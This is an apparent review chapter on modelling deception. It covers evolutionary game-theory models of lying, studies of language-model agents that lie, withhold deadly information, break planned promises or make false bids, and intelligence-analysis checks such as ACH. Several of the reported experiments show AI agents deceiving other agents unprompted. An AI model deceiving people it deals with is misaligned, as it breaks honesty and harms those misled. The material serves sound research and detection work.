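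A different game also shows that raising the cost of deceit can have unexpected effects. *Costly hide and seek pays* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) models conditional cooperators, who help anyone they don't recognise as a defector. They may recognise open defectors, but never deceitful ones, who give up some of their payoff to look cooperative. Cooperators beat open defectors if they recognise them often enough, open defectors beat deceitful ones because they avoid the cost of hiding, and deceitful defectors beat cooperators if that cost is low.

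On a square lattice where cooperators recognised every open defector, raising the cost of hiding at first increased the share of deceitful defectors. The higher cost hurt deceitful defectors, but it hurt their main rivals, the open defectors, more. Once the open defectors had died out, further increases reduced deceit, and above a cost of about 0.4 only cooperators survived. At some settings, better recognition of open defectors also failed to help cooperators, because deceitful defectors replaced the open ones.

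These results depend on cooperators never detecting the deceitful strategy. Szolnoki and Perc say that if cooperators could detect it, giving up some payoff to hide would always be a disadvantage. Models need to include open free-riders as well as deceivers, because a policy that drives out one may benefit the other. A model containing only liars and honest agents would not show this effect.

### Whether the cycle ends

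In *When Less is More*, Vieira and Fontanari (2025) separate senders (sources) from receivers (analysts), so senders copy only other senders and receivers copy only other receivers. A sender sees a coin toss and reports it truthfully or falsely. A receiver believes the report or assumes the opposite. The receiver wins if its answer is right, and otherwise the sender wins.

With infinitely many agents, the standard equations give endless cycles. When most receivers believe, lying spreads. Disbelief then spreads, truth-telling becomes the way to mislead, and belief returns. With a finite number of agents and no mutation, chance always ended the cycle, leaving one strategy in each role. The time this took grew in proportion to population size.

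In large populations, the role with less at stake usually won. Suppose the difference between winning and losing is 2 points for sources and 1 for analysts. Sources then copy successful colleagues twice as readily as analysts do, so they are likely to settle on a single strategy first. If they settle on lying, some analysts still disbelieve them, and disbelief spreads until every analyst reaches the right answer. If analysts had more at stake, they would probably settle first and the sources would exploit them.

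This result does not justify telling real analysts to care less, because it requires that higher stakes speed up copying and that nobody ever retries an abandoned strategy. If one source started telling the truth after every analyst had learned to disbelieve, it would win, others would copy it, and the cycle would restart. Song and colleagues' simulations also suggest this, since their cycles continued with a mutation rate of one in 100,000, but without mutation most runs eventually ended with a single strategy.

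Hartvigsen (2026), in *The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model*, models agents on a lattice that copy whatever move an opponent says it made last, though the opponent may lie. An agent's probability of telling the truth can evolve, but its underlying type, cooperator or defector, changes only when a neighbour's strategy replaces its own. Mixed populations became truthful cooperators if they began by telling the truth at least 75% of the time, and lying defectors if they began at 65%.

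Lying defectors did surprisingly well, scoring 20 points per round compared with 24 for truthful cooperators. They kept tricking one another into cooperating, so each gained from some meetings what it lost in others. Defectors who ignored what others said scored only 8. Modellers therefore have to record lies separately from scores, because a higher average score is not evidence of honesty.

Hartvigsen suggests that a society seeking cooperation might hope to keep lying below 25%. But that threshold depends on the payoffs and on agents trusting reports of past behaviour, and no data connect it to human societies. The paper also contradicts itself, stating in one passage that truthful cooperators resist invaders and in another that a single lying defector could take over their community.

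Results on the effect of space also differ between models. Hartvigsen found that playing neighbours rather than random opponents mattered least of the five factors tested. In Szolnoki and Perc's model, cooperators and open defectors could coexist on a lattice but not in a well-mixed population. The peaks in Song and colleagues' results shifted considerably between networks. Space may have little effect on which side wins from a mixed start but a large effect on which strategies can coexist, so a modeller should run both spatial and well-mixed versions.

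### Which lies the models include

Almost all these models assume that deception benefits the deceiver at the target's expense. *Evolution of honesty in higher-order social networks* (2021) distinguishes four types of lie. Black lies help the liar and hurt the listener, altruistic white lies hurt the liar and help the listener, Pareto white lies help both, and spiteful lies hurt both. *The evolution of lying in well-mixed populations* (2019) studied all four and found that the dynamics depend on the type. A model in which every lie is black can't show whether a policy against lying would also remove tactful lies that help people get along.

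Models can also differ on whether deception leaves a population badly off. In *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, agents' goals evolve along with their ability to deceive, and agents give up some of their payoff for greater ability. Only efficient populations, which don't waste available payoffs, can be stable in this model. In the public goods game, by contrast, deceivers left most of the population free-riding. Both results could hold, because a population may never reach a stable state and could instead keep moving from one wasteful state to another.

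### One deceiver or many

The northern attack has one deceiver and one target. Adding agents can produce three different problems.

When one source lies to several analysts, they are more likely to catch the lie if they share what they find. Suppose each has a 9% chance of catching it, roughly the earlier figure for analysts who consider the possibility of deception in one report out of five. If five analysts work independently and then share their findings, the chance that at least one catches the lie is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38%. In the toy example, that would be just enough to make lying unprofitable, provided that the source gains the same 3 points however many analysts it fools. The 2021 public goods model partly accounts for the number of targets, because a deceiver's mental effort grows with the number of agents it has to convince. *Evolution of honesty in higher-order social networks*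 extends the sender–receiver game from pairs to groups. Neither approach represents a deceiver who tells different stories to different people and has to keep them from meeting.

Many deceivers with one target can create false agreement. Suppose an analyst thinks northern and southern attacks are equally likely, and believes that each source is right 70% of the time. Three independent reports of a northern attack would raise its probability to 93%. If one enemy officer wrote all three, the analyst should give them no more weight than a single report, which would raise the probability to 70% at most. A model of this kind of deception needs deceivers who coordinate and a target who may or may not suspect that they do. *GroupGuard* (2026) models such coordination among language-model agents, where attackers endorse one another's claims or jointly discredit an honest member.

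Most population models have many deceivers and many targets. *Dynamics of deceptive interactions in social networks* (2015) models them with opinions rather than fixed strategies. Each agent has one number for what it thinks and another for what it tells its neighbours, and the gap between them measures how much it is lying. An agent can lie to seem more like a neighbour or less like one, so the model covers both flattery and hostility.

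The evolutionary models above, by contrast, have many deceivers but no conspiracies. In the public goods game, deceivers don't recognise one another, so each spends effort on convincing other deceivers. At the average shares in set-up 2, about 60% of the agents a deceiver has to convince are deceivers. If deceivers could identify each other, the effort of deceiving would fall by the same proportion, and honest agents would find it even harder to recover.

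## Using language models as the agents

The deceivers in the earlier sections can do only what a programmer specified. The BDI source in the northern attack can say that the bridging equipment has moved north or deny it, but it can't invent supporting details, such as a cousin who drives one of the trucks. To build the source from a language model, the modeller writes a briefing in English that says where the equipment is and what the analyst should be led to believe, and lets the model compose its own messages. The source can then answer questions nobody anticipated and find strategies the modeller never considered.

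With a language model, the modeller no longer has a list of the agent's beliefs and goals. The model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, and researchers can explain only parts of what those numbers do. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe a partial substitute in *Understanding Large Language Models*. Researchers recorded the activity inside a small model, Llama-3-8B, while it processed true and false statements, and trained a simple classifier on the recordings. The classifier distinguished unambiguous truths from lies with 94% accuracy. Such a classifier might show that a model has registered a statement as false, but not that the model has the goal of making anyone believe that statement. The experiments below score deception from what the agents wrote and did.

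### Deception without instructions

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models in a game for four agents and four rooms. Three rooms hold food, and the fourth is a "death room". An agent scores 2 points for having a food room to itself, 1 for sharing it with one other, 0 for sharing it with more, and −1 for entering the death room. One agent knows which room is deadly, and the others don't know that anyone knows. The agents talk for 35 seconds and then have another 35 to choose rooms. The informed agent is told that its knowledge is secret and asked to maximise its score, but it isn't told to deceive.

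The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of 392 runs. The rate was 6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs. Deception gained the informed agent little, because it got a food room to itself in about 91% of runs whether or not it behaved deceptively.

These rates depend on a broad definition. Casey and colleagues count an agent as deceptive if it neither shares what it knows nor uses it to help the others, which is close to Chisholm and Feehan's view that keeping someone from a true belief is deception. Mahon would say that much of this leaves people ignorant rather than deceiving them. Grok 4.6 mostly stayed silent or endorsed a plan that sent someone else to the death room, and if those responses didn't count as deception, its rate would fall from 100% to 31%. Even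 proposing that another agent take the death room is ambiguous. The other agents assume that everyone is guessing, so an agent that says "you take the third room" isn't telling them that the room is safe, but it is encouraging the false belief that it is guessing too.

In another version, every agent learned that one of them knew the deadly room. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, and from 90% to 0% in GPT-5.6 Sol. But the number of runs classified as deceptive because of a false statement about a room or the agent's own knowledge rose from 1 to 42. In 39 of those, the informed agent denied having the information when asked. These denials are much closer to lies in the traditional sense than most of the behaviour in the original game. A modeller who reported only the overall deception rate would miss this rise in false statements.

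### Broken promises and changed minds

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) compares what agents announced with what they did. Twenty copies of gpt-5-mini each built up industry and armed forces and could attack their neighbours. They all used up a shared environment, and if it ran out, everyone lost. After 96 exploratory simulations, the researchers concentrated on settings where most populations survived. Each turn, agents announced whom, if anyone, they would attack next. Of about 18,700 announcements, 44% were false when the instructions didn't mention lying and 65% when they permitted it.

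An announcement counts as false if the agent did something else on the next turn. An agent might sincerely announce an attack, see that the neighbour has doubled its army, and call it off. In nearly all false announcements, the agent either called off an attack or attacked a different neighbour. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4% to 2% of cases.

The difference between the two rates is better evidence of dishonesty than either rate alone. Agents should change their minds about as often with permission to lie as without it, so permission probably caused most of the extra 21 percentage points. But some agents may have taken permission to mean that announcements didn't matter and stopped trying to make them accurate, which Frankfurt would call bullshit rather than lying.

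Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, separate lies from changes of mind by asking each agent for a private plan before its public announcement. They count a broken promise as premeditated if the plan was to announce one action and take another. They tested GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in groups of five, over ten rounds of six games, with about 126,000 decisions in total.

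The results varied widely between games. In a game where diners split a bill and each gains by ordering the expensive meal, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its promises, and more than 96% of those breaches were planned. In another game, where one player must make a sacrifice or everyone loses, only 4.5% of its broken promises were planned. A study that compared only words and actions would have treated both cases as the same behaviour. Nobody knows how the 44% in the sustainability game would divide between planned and unplanned.

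A planned false promise may still not deceive anyone. Agents rated their trust in one another from 1 to 5 after each round, and GPT-5.2's ratings in the diners' game stayed between about 1.0 and 1.2. Agents with so little trust can't often have believed the promises. In the same game, Llama broke 98.4% of its promises by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. All five Llama agents were better off than the GPT-5.2 agents, so these false promises would not meet Skyrms's requirement that deception harm the receiver.

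*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study by the same team, tested nine models in single-round games and found that they broke their promises in about 56.6% of scenarios. Most of the models did not mention in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. They may not have treated the announcement as binding, or they may have left the conflict out of their written reasoning.

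### False statements and errors

When a language model says something false, it may simply be wrong. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) therefore checks what the model knows before scoring its answers. Its agents work in customer service, where the company has an incentive to withhold something customers are owed. A false denial counts as deception only if the model has shown that it knows about the entitlement. Across 112 cases and 18 models, uninstructed deception varied substantially between model families and types of business.

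*DecepEval* (2026) gives models two versions of each of its 1,532 tasks, one neutral and one with an inducement to deceive, such as pressure or a reward. The tasks state the relevant facts explicitly. A model that makes the same mistake in both versions probably can't do the task, but a mistake it makes only when it would benefit is harder to explain as inability. All nine models tested deceived more often with an inducement.

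A bidding experiment by Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, also gives agents the truth in advance. Two agents compete for a contract in each of 50 scenarios, and each has a private profile of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. One copy of GPT-4o plays the client and sees only the bids. Another acts as auditor and compares the bids with the profiles. After a session, the agent reviews what happened and rewrites its own instructions. Ying and colleagues ran this three times for each of six models, with these results for two of them:

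| Model and instructions | Contracts won, before and after | Turns containing a false claim, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, lying permitted | 12%, 56% | 70%, 82% |
| GPT-5, lying not mentioned | 6%, 48% | 64%, 78% |

The other models changed in the same direction. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy, but their experiment doesn't test that. Each agent rewrote its instructions only once, and no population of deceivers had to resist honest newcomers, as it would in the evolutionary models. Deception was also widespread from the start, so the experiment doesn't show it spreading among honest agents. Agents made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of their first bidding sessions, even without permission, and later became more deceptive and more successful.

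The comparison with honest strategies is weaker still. Some agents were guided to favour truthfulness when they rewrote their instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contract. Ying and colleagues say that honest agents need more intense rhetoric to win, but they measure intensity by counting deceptive claims per session. That count rose to 5.3 or 5.4 for Gemini and Kimi K2, compared with about 3.7 for agents without guidance. The experiment can't show how well honest strategies work, because the agents guided towards truthfulness made more deceptive claims.

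### Vague talk and silent acts

In the game *Among Us*, a few impostors secretly kill their crewmates, who try to finish their tasks and vote the impostors out. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) reports on 1,100 text-only games with four to eight copies of Llama 3.2. Google's Gemini sorted deceptive remarks using categories from interpersonal deception theory, and classed 91.2% as equivocation (vague or evasive talk), 2.2% as false statements and 0.7% as concealment. None of these was reliably linked to winning.

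Some of the equivocation may have been ordinary vagueness. The list of categories doesn't include one for honest remarks, and Milkowski and Weninger applied it to crewmates as well as impostors. About 98% of what the agents said consisted of suggestions or requests, such as a proposal to check a particular room. Milkowski and Weninger also found more equivocation in games where players voted more people out, and interpreted this as a response to social pressure. But each of those votes follows a meeting in which all the survivors speak, so these games contain more talk of every kind.

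*Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) moved the game into the three-dimensional world of Minecraft so that agents could also deceive through their movements. An impostor might stand at a workstation and pretend to do a crewmate's job, or walk past a body without reporting it. Two of the researchers identified 23 types of deceptive act in 48 game logs. A language model then looked for these in other matches. The team ran 192 matches with two models while varying the agents' memory, planning and instructions, and another 1,152 matches among 12 models.

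The proportions differed greatly from those in the text-only game. In each of the six models whose acts the team analysed in the larger set, false statements made up 29% to 51% of deceptive acts and equivocation at most 1%. The newer models may rely more on false statements than Llama 3.2 did, but the two teams used different categories, so the figures aren't enough to establish which kinds of deception language models favour.

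In the 192 matches, the acts most closely linked to winning were killing when no witness was near (a correlation of 0.43) and fleeing afterwards (0.41). Impostors can win by killing crewmates until the two sides are equal in number, so they will tend to win matches with more kills, whether or not the kills deceive anyone. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of the behaviour they label deceptive may just be good play. Pretending to do a job is a clearer case of deception. The three most successful models did this 12.6 times per match and the three least successful 1.9 times, but across the 192 matches it had almost no correlation with winning.

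The program around the model can matter as much as the model. When GPT-4.1-mini played every role, changing only how crewmates remembered and planned cut the impostors' win rate from 60% to 25%. When impostors had only a first-person view, they killed nobody in ten games, so Ahn and colleagues gave all players a text map. A modeller should therefore report each agent's memory, planning and information along with the model's name.

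### Whether written reasoning shows intention

Several of these studies look for intention in text that the agent writes for itself. Shi and colleagues use the agent's plan, Ying and colleagues use its reflections on the last session, and Ahn and colleagues use a private line that states the purpose of each act. Such text can be informative, but the model writes it on request, and the text may not describe what caused the action. *When Agents Lie* acknowledges this and calls its measure self-reported premeditation. Asking an agent separately what it will announce and what it will do may even suggest to it that the two could differ. Casey and colleagues leave their agents' private thoughts out of the scoring.

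The test of intention from causal games doesn't need such text. Suppose a language-model source says that the equipment has moved north in 90 runs out of 100. The modeller repeats the runs with one change to the briefing, which now states that the analyst is already certain of a northern attack and that nothing the source says can alter this. If the source now makes the claim in only 10 runs, it was usually making it to convince the analyst. If it still makes the claim in 88, it has some other reason, perhaps that the briefing mentions the equipment. A third set of runs, with an irrelevant change of similar length, would show how much rewording alone affects the results. *DecepEval*'s paired tasks apply a similar idea to inducements.

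The studies of interacting agents compare with the philosophers' definitions as follows:

| Study | What it counts as deception | Nearest definition | Whether the evidence meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues | Failing to share or use knowledge to help others | Chisholm and Feehan's | Mostly; much of it would fail Mahon's |
| Bhandary and colleagues | Doing something other than what was announced | Lying about one's intentions | No, because it includes changes of mind |
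| *When Agents Lie* | Announcing one action while planning another | Lying about one's intentions | Partly; the plan is self-reported, and others may not be meant to believe the promise |
| Ying and colleagues | False claims made to win a contract | The traditional definition of lying | Largely; the agents had the facts, but their intentions are self-reported |
| Milkowski and Weninger | Vague, incomplete or false remarks | Buller and Burgoon's types of deceptive message | No, because honest remarks can be vague |
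| Ahn and colleagues | 23 types of speech and movement | Artiga and Paternotte's | For faked jobs, yes; for flight and unwitnessed kills, unclear |

These measures all count attempts at deception, or behaviour that looks like attempts, whether or not the target ends up with a false belief. To count successful deceptions, a modeller has to ask the target what it believes before and after each message, preferably in a separate copy of the conversation so that the question doesn't make the target suspicious.

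### Training agents to resist deception

*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used communication theory and theory of mind to train a detector. Its dataset contains 5,000 remarks from 250 simulated games of Avalon, in which two evil players secretly sabotage a team of five. A language model wrote 3,900 of the remarks, using a given role, skill level and one of 37 tactics for each. The designers assigned these tactics in the first round, and GPT-5.2 chose them in later rounds. Because each tactic was chosen before the remark was written, this method avoids much of the problem of measuring intention. The tactics form a grid based on how the speaker treats information (openly, selectively, carelessly or falsely) and the speaker's aim (to cooperate, protect themselves, exploit the situation or sabotage others). The grid draws on interpersonal deception theory, information manipulation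 theory 2, truth-default theory and the work of Frankfurt and Carson.

For each round, an investigator then writes two explanations of every other player's behaviour, one assuming the player is good and one assuming they are evil. It also rates its suspicion of each player and records what they seem to believe. For strong suspects, it also reasons about what they want the investigator to believe.

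Saad and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 225 of these games and tested it on the other 25. The best version identified both evil players in 18 games, compared with 12 for the same model without this training and about four for guessing. Claude Opus 5.5, a far more powerful model, also solved 18. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 12.

The experiment gives weaker evidence of how much the theories helped. A version trained without the tactic labels solved 16 games on average over three training runs, and the best version was trained only once, so the labels may have added nothing. Every trained version learned to reason about the players' beliefs, so no comparison isolates the effect of theory of mind. The tactics also reveal the players' roles, because only good players received cooperative tactics and only evil players received tactics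 of exploitation or sabotage. A detector could therefore do well by recognising how a particular language model writes each tactic.

Human liars don't follow such rules, and the results on 20 games played by people were mixed. Every trained version got better at identifying evil players round by round. But in its final verdicts, the best detector from the simulated games named exactly the right players in only 35% of the human games. The untrained model did so in 20% or 40%, depending on the prompt. An agency that wanted to use such a detector on real sources would first need to test it on people.

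Resisting deception also means believing honest warnings. When the informed agent in *Four Bridges* was honest, 44% of the players who voiced doubts about its warning entered the death room, compared with 21% of those who didn't. Every AVCORP game has exactly two evil players, so the detector never learns the harm of suspecting an entirely honest group. In *Four Bridges*, making all the players aware that one of them had the information was simpler and worked better. The share of honest runs in which an uninformed player entered the death room fell from 88% to 0.4%.

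How the warning is written may also matter. Casey and colleagues made an open model more honest by adjusting its internal activity and, separately, by training it further. Both methods nearly eliminated deception, but listeners doubted the adjusted model's longer warnings in 4% of cases and the further-trained model's one-line warnings in 37%.

### When to use which kind of agent

A language model is the right choice for studying language models themselves, or for discovering lies that nobody has thought of. It also suits an exercise in which a human analyst has to question a source freely. A BDI agent is better for showing how one false belief leads to another, or for counting deceptions under an exact definition. Experiments with BDI agents are also easier to repeat, since a company can change or withdraw a language model.

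Simple agents can be a useful comparison even when the subject is language models. Bhandary and colleagues compared their language-model agents with agents that followed fixed rules for production and attack. The rule-based agents that matched most closely reproduced the overall trends in resources and fighting, but not the effects of changing the instructions. The overall trends can therefore be explained without sophisticated reasoning.

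The two kinds of agent can also work together, with a BDI program deciding what to say and a language model putting it into words. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) describes such a system for training child-helpline volunteers, and recommends using the language model alongside the BDI system, not in place of it. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes ChatBDI, which connects language models to agents based on Jason, the language that Sarkadi and colleagues used for their deceiver. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) reports little work on integrating language models into agent toolkits, so modellers may have to build much of the connection themselves.

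The main difficulty is keeping what the language model writes consistent with the program's record. Suppose the BDI source decides to say that the equipment has moved north, and the language model writes, "It left on Monday. I watched it go." The source has told two extra lies that aren't in its list of intentions. The program should therefore translate each message back into separate statements before sending it, and remove or record any that the source didn't choose. The analyst's side needs a similar check. If the language model translates "the equipment may have moved north" as E, without the uncertainty, the analyst gains a false belief from a translation error, and the program will attribute it to the source.

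## Testing for deception in intelligence analysis

Most of the targets of deception discussed so far have had one source to believe or doubt. An intelligence analyst usually has several, and an enemy who knows about some of them can arrange what those sources show. Analysts can't look up the enemy's intentions as a modeller can, so they rely on checklists and methods for comparing rival explanations.

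### Hiding the real and showing the false

Barton Whaley, a historian of deception, divided it into hiding what is real and showing what is false. His 1982 paper *Towards a General Theory of Deception* names three ways of doing each, which EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks disinformation, uses to classify propaganda. Suppose the enemy plans to attack in the south and wants the analyst to expect a northern attack:

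| Aim | Method | How the enemy might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the real | Masking: make it invisible | Park the bridging equipment under trees in the south |
| Hide the real | Repackaging: disguise it | Make the bridging trucks look like fuel trucks |
| Hide the real | Dazzling: confuse the observer | Leak reports that place the equipment in six different towns |
| Show the false | Mimicking: imitate the real thing | Send ordinary trucks north with frames that look like bridge sections |
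| Show the false | Inventing: create something new | Forge an order for a northern attack |
| Show the false | Decoying: draw attention elsewhere | Shell the northern front |

A deceiver can mask a fact by leaving it out. In one of EUvsDisinfo's examples, a news story reported that Gerhard Schröder, a former German chancellor, considered Russia's annexation of Crimea legitimate. The story left out that Schröder chaired a state-controlled Russian oil company.

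The U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone?* (1989) describes how a military planner combines these methods. The planner first decides what the enemy should believe. The story must be simple, credible and consistent, and the enemy must be able to confirm it from other sources. The planner then identifies the features that would reveal the real operation, hides or changes them, and gives the false operation the features the enemy would look for.

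The source in the northern attack only shows the false, by saying that the equipment has moved north (E). If the equipment stands in the open in the south, one photograph can disprove the claim. A fuller model would give the deceiver several channels and limited resources for hiding things, and let the analyst decide where to look.

### Why deceivers tell people what they expect

Heuer (1981), a CIA veteran, argues in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that it is far easier to strengthen a target's existing belief than to change it. People fit new information into what they already think, so leaks and contradictory reports do less damage to a deception than the deceiver might fear. During the Second World War, British intelligence tried to discredit one of its German double agents to make the others look more trustworthy. The Germans refused to believe he was disloyal, however blatantly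 he behaved.

Heuer supports the argument with Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where it was attempted, and 79% of the cases exploited what the target already believed. In every case the target had some warning. These figures show that deception often works despite leaks. They don't show that it works better when it fits the target's expectations, because they don't give separate success rates for deceptions that did and didn't fit.

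Whaley also found ten cases in which detailed plans for an attack reached the enemy in advance. Five sets of plans were fakes, and the enemy believed all five. The other five were genuine, and the enemy dismissed four of them as fakes. The enemy was therefore right in one case out of ten, whereas random guessing would be right in five on average. However, Whaley was collecting cases of surprise and deception. An army that obtained genuine plans and believed them would probably not have been surprised, so such successes are less likely to be in his collection.

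Being more alert to deception doesn't necessarily help. An alert analyst trusts all the evidence less and so relies more on what they already believed. Heuer points out that the reports they then dismiss will almost certainly be those that don't fit their beliefs. If the deception was designed to match their expectations, they will reject the true reports and keep the false ones. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was most likely a cover for an Egyptian attack, but Sadat came and no attack followed.

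Abraham Ben-Zvi proposed a different remedy after studying five surprise attacks, including Pearl Harbor. In each one, the victims had specific reports of preparations but discounted them because of broader assumptions, such as the American belief that Japan wanted to avoid war at all costs. Ben-Zvi recommended giving such reports more weight. Heuer replied that the study left out alarming reports that analysts were right to discount, so following this advice in every case would produce more false alarms.

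Impressions also persist after the evidence for them is discredited. In one experiment, researchers told participants that they were good or bad at telling real suicide notes from fictitious ones, then revealed that the scores had been decided in advance. Participants kept much of their false impression of their ability. Similarly, an analyst who learns that a trusted source was working for the enemy may still believe some of what the source reported. A program in Jason can delete every belief labelled with that source's name, but a model of a human analyst should keep some of them.

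### The standard checks

Analysts usually start by asking whether the enemy has a motive, an opportunity and the means to deceive them. In the northern attack, the enemy would gain if the analyst's army sent its reserves to the wrong place, could reach the analyst through the source, and would need only a few messages. Almost any enemy at war has a motive to deceive, so a "yes" to these questions adds little. But an enemy who doesn't know that the source exists can't be using it to pass on a false story, so a "no" can be much more informative.

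Analysts can also check how often the enemy has used deception in the past. They can easily overestimate this, because a successful deception is more memorable than an attack without one, and because people tend to attribute an enemy's behaviour to a devious character. An analyst who remembers four feints by this enemy should also count its attacks without feints. If there were 20 attacks in all, the enemy used a feint in one in five.

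To check for control over sources, analysts ask who could have tampered with each one. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008) has them consider an informant's record, motives and access to the information, and whether the people under observation know what can be photographed from above. If the enemy knows when the aircraft passes, a photograph of the equipment in the south may be no more reliable than the informant's word.

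The last check is on the quality of the evidence, which the Defense Intelligence Agency wants analysts to judge separately from the source. An excellent source may openly pass on a third-hand rumour, while a source with a poor record may have important information. The primer warns against circular reporting, in which several reports turn out to repeat one original. It also says that analysts too often leave deception for a separate review instead of considering it as they judge each source and report.

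### India's nuclear tests

In May 1998 India tested nuclear weapons, which surprised American intelligence. Admiral Jeremiah, who presented a review of the failure, said the agencies had reported "no indication the Indians would test in the near term". Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, argues that this treated an unproven hypothesis as disproved. India had a reason to hide its preparations, because other countries would have pressed it to stop. An analyst who considered that India might be hiding them would have asked whether it was able to, and whether American intelligence could have detected the concealment.

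How much an analyst should infer from seeing no preparations depends on how well India can hide them. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that India will test soon. If preparations would be visible 95% of the time, seeing none should lower that chance to about 1%. If India can hide them so well that they would be visible only 30% of the time, seeing none should lower it only to about 15%.

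Heuer thinks that comparing hypotheses systematically would have made analysts more aware of a possible Indian deception. That is plausible, but he judged this after the tests. The same reasoning would have raised suspicion of any country with a motive to test in secret, including those that were not preparing a test.

### ACH step by step

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of the same book, sets out ACH in eight steps. The first is to list the hypotheses, preferably in a group, because people are bad at thinking of all the possibilities alone. For the northern attack, each hypothesis should cover both where the attack will come and whether the source is controlled, meaning that the source reports what the enemy dictates. In a list of "north", "south" and "the source is controlled", the third hypothesis wouldn't compete with the other two, because it could be true alongside either.

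In the second step, the analyst lists the evidence, including assumptions and things that are missing. The third is to fill in a matrix one row at a time, marking whether each item is consistent (C) or inconsistent (I) with each hypothesis:

| Evidence | North; source honest | South; source honestly mistaken | South; source controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source claims to have watched the equipment go north on Monday | C | I | C |
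| The source's earlier reports on minor matters were accurate | C | C | C |
| The enemy would gain if the reserves went to the wrong place | C | C | C |
| The log of a bridge on the main road north shows no convoy | I | C | C |
| A photograph from Tuesday shows the equipment in the south | I | C | C |
| Inconsistent items | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The fourth step removes evidence that doesn't help to choose between the hypotheses, so the second and third rows can go. Accurate reports on minor matters don't rule out control, as in the earlier example of the source who lied only about major attacks.

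In the fifth step, the analyst reads down the columns to find the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which here is that the source is controlled. The number of inconsistencies is only a rough guide because some matter more than others, and according to the chapter, the analyst must make the decision.

The sixth step is to recheck the few items of evidence that the result depends on, and to consider deception again. The photograph might show inflatable bridges, so the matrix needs another hypothesis: the attack will come in the north, the source is honest and the enemy staged the photograph. Only the bridge log would count against this hypothesis. The analyst should therefore ask whether the enemy is using the source or the photograph to deceive, because the two possibilities lead to opposite conclusions.

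The analyst then reports the likelihood of every hypothesis and names future events that would change the assessment, such as field hospitals appearing behind the northern front. Naming these events in advance makes them harder to explain away later.

The matrix also tends to favour deception, a weakness that the procedure doesn't remove. It favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, and the hypothesis that the source is controlled has none, because a clever enemy could have arranged almost anything. Heuer made a similar point in 1981, when he wrote that a hypothesis of deception, once assumed, is almost immune to disproof. The 1999 chapter adds to the problem by advising analysts to keep the possibility of deception alive until they have disproved it or searched systematically and found nothing, since a search will also find nothing if the deception is good.

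The chapter suggests replacing each C or I with the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true. This helps because a C in both columns hides any difference in how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. For example, a careful deceiver would have tried to hide the equipment, so a clear photograph of it in the south is less likely if the enemy controls the source than if the source made an honest mistake.

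### Trials of ACH

The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) reports that Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) with less formal methods in 2000 and found a significant advantage for ACH. Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004), in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, tested 24 people for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. ACH reduced the bias only in participants without experience of analysis. Those with experience had shown less of it to begin with.

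*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports the most detailed trial. It randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts, with an average of 14 months' experience, to two groups. One group had half a day's training in ACH and used it, while the other worked without it. Both groups had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captive belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe.

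| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability given all the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% |

In the ACH group, 36% correctly chose Conda, compared with 33% of the others and the 25% expected from guessing. With so few analysts, the true effect of ACH on accuracy could be anywhere from a drop of about 24 percentage points to a gain of about 29. The trial found no sign of a benefit, but it can't rule out a fairly large one.

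The study gives clearer evidence about how the analysts worked. More of the ACH group than of the untrained analysts considered which items of evidence could separate the hypotheses (80% to 32%) and checked how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions (60% to 4%). But fewer of them used the population shares (12% to 52%). This omission matters because the 12 characteristics alone fit Acanda about as well as Conda, and only the population shares make Conda the much better answer. ACH has no step for such starting probabilities, so an analyst who thought a northern attack unlikely before the source reported could easily leave that judgement out of the analysis too.

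The trained analysts also departed from the method. Only 20% chose a hypothesis by considering inconsistent evidence alone, as ACH requires, and 36% reached a conclusion that didn't match their own matrix. Defenders of ACH could argue that the trial tested a short course rather than the method itself. Dhami and colleagues agree that researchers should test ACH as designed, but note that intelligence organisations also change it. A British defence manual tells analysts to score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores, instead of counting inconsistencies.

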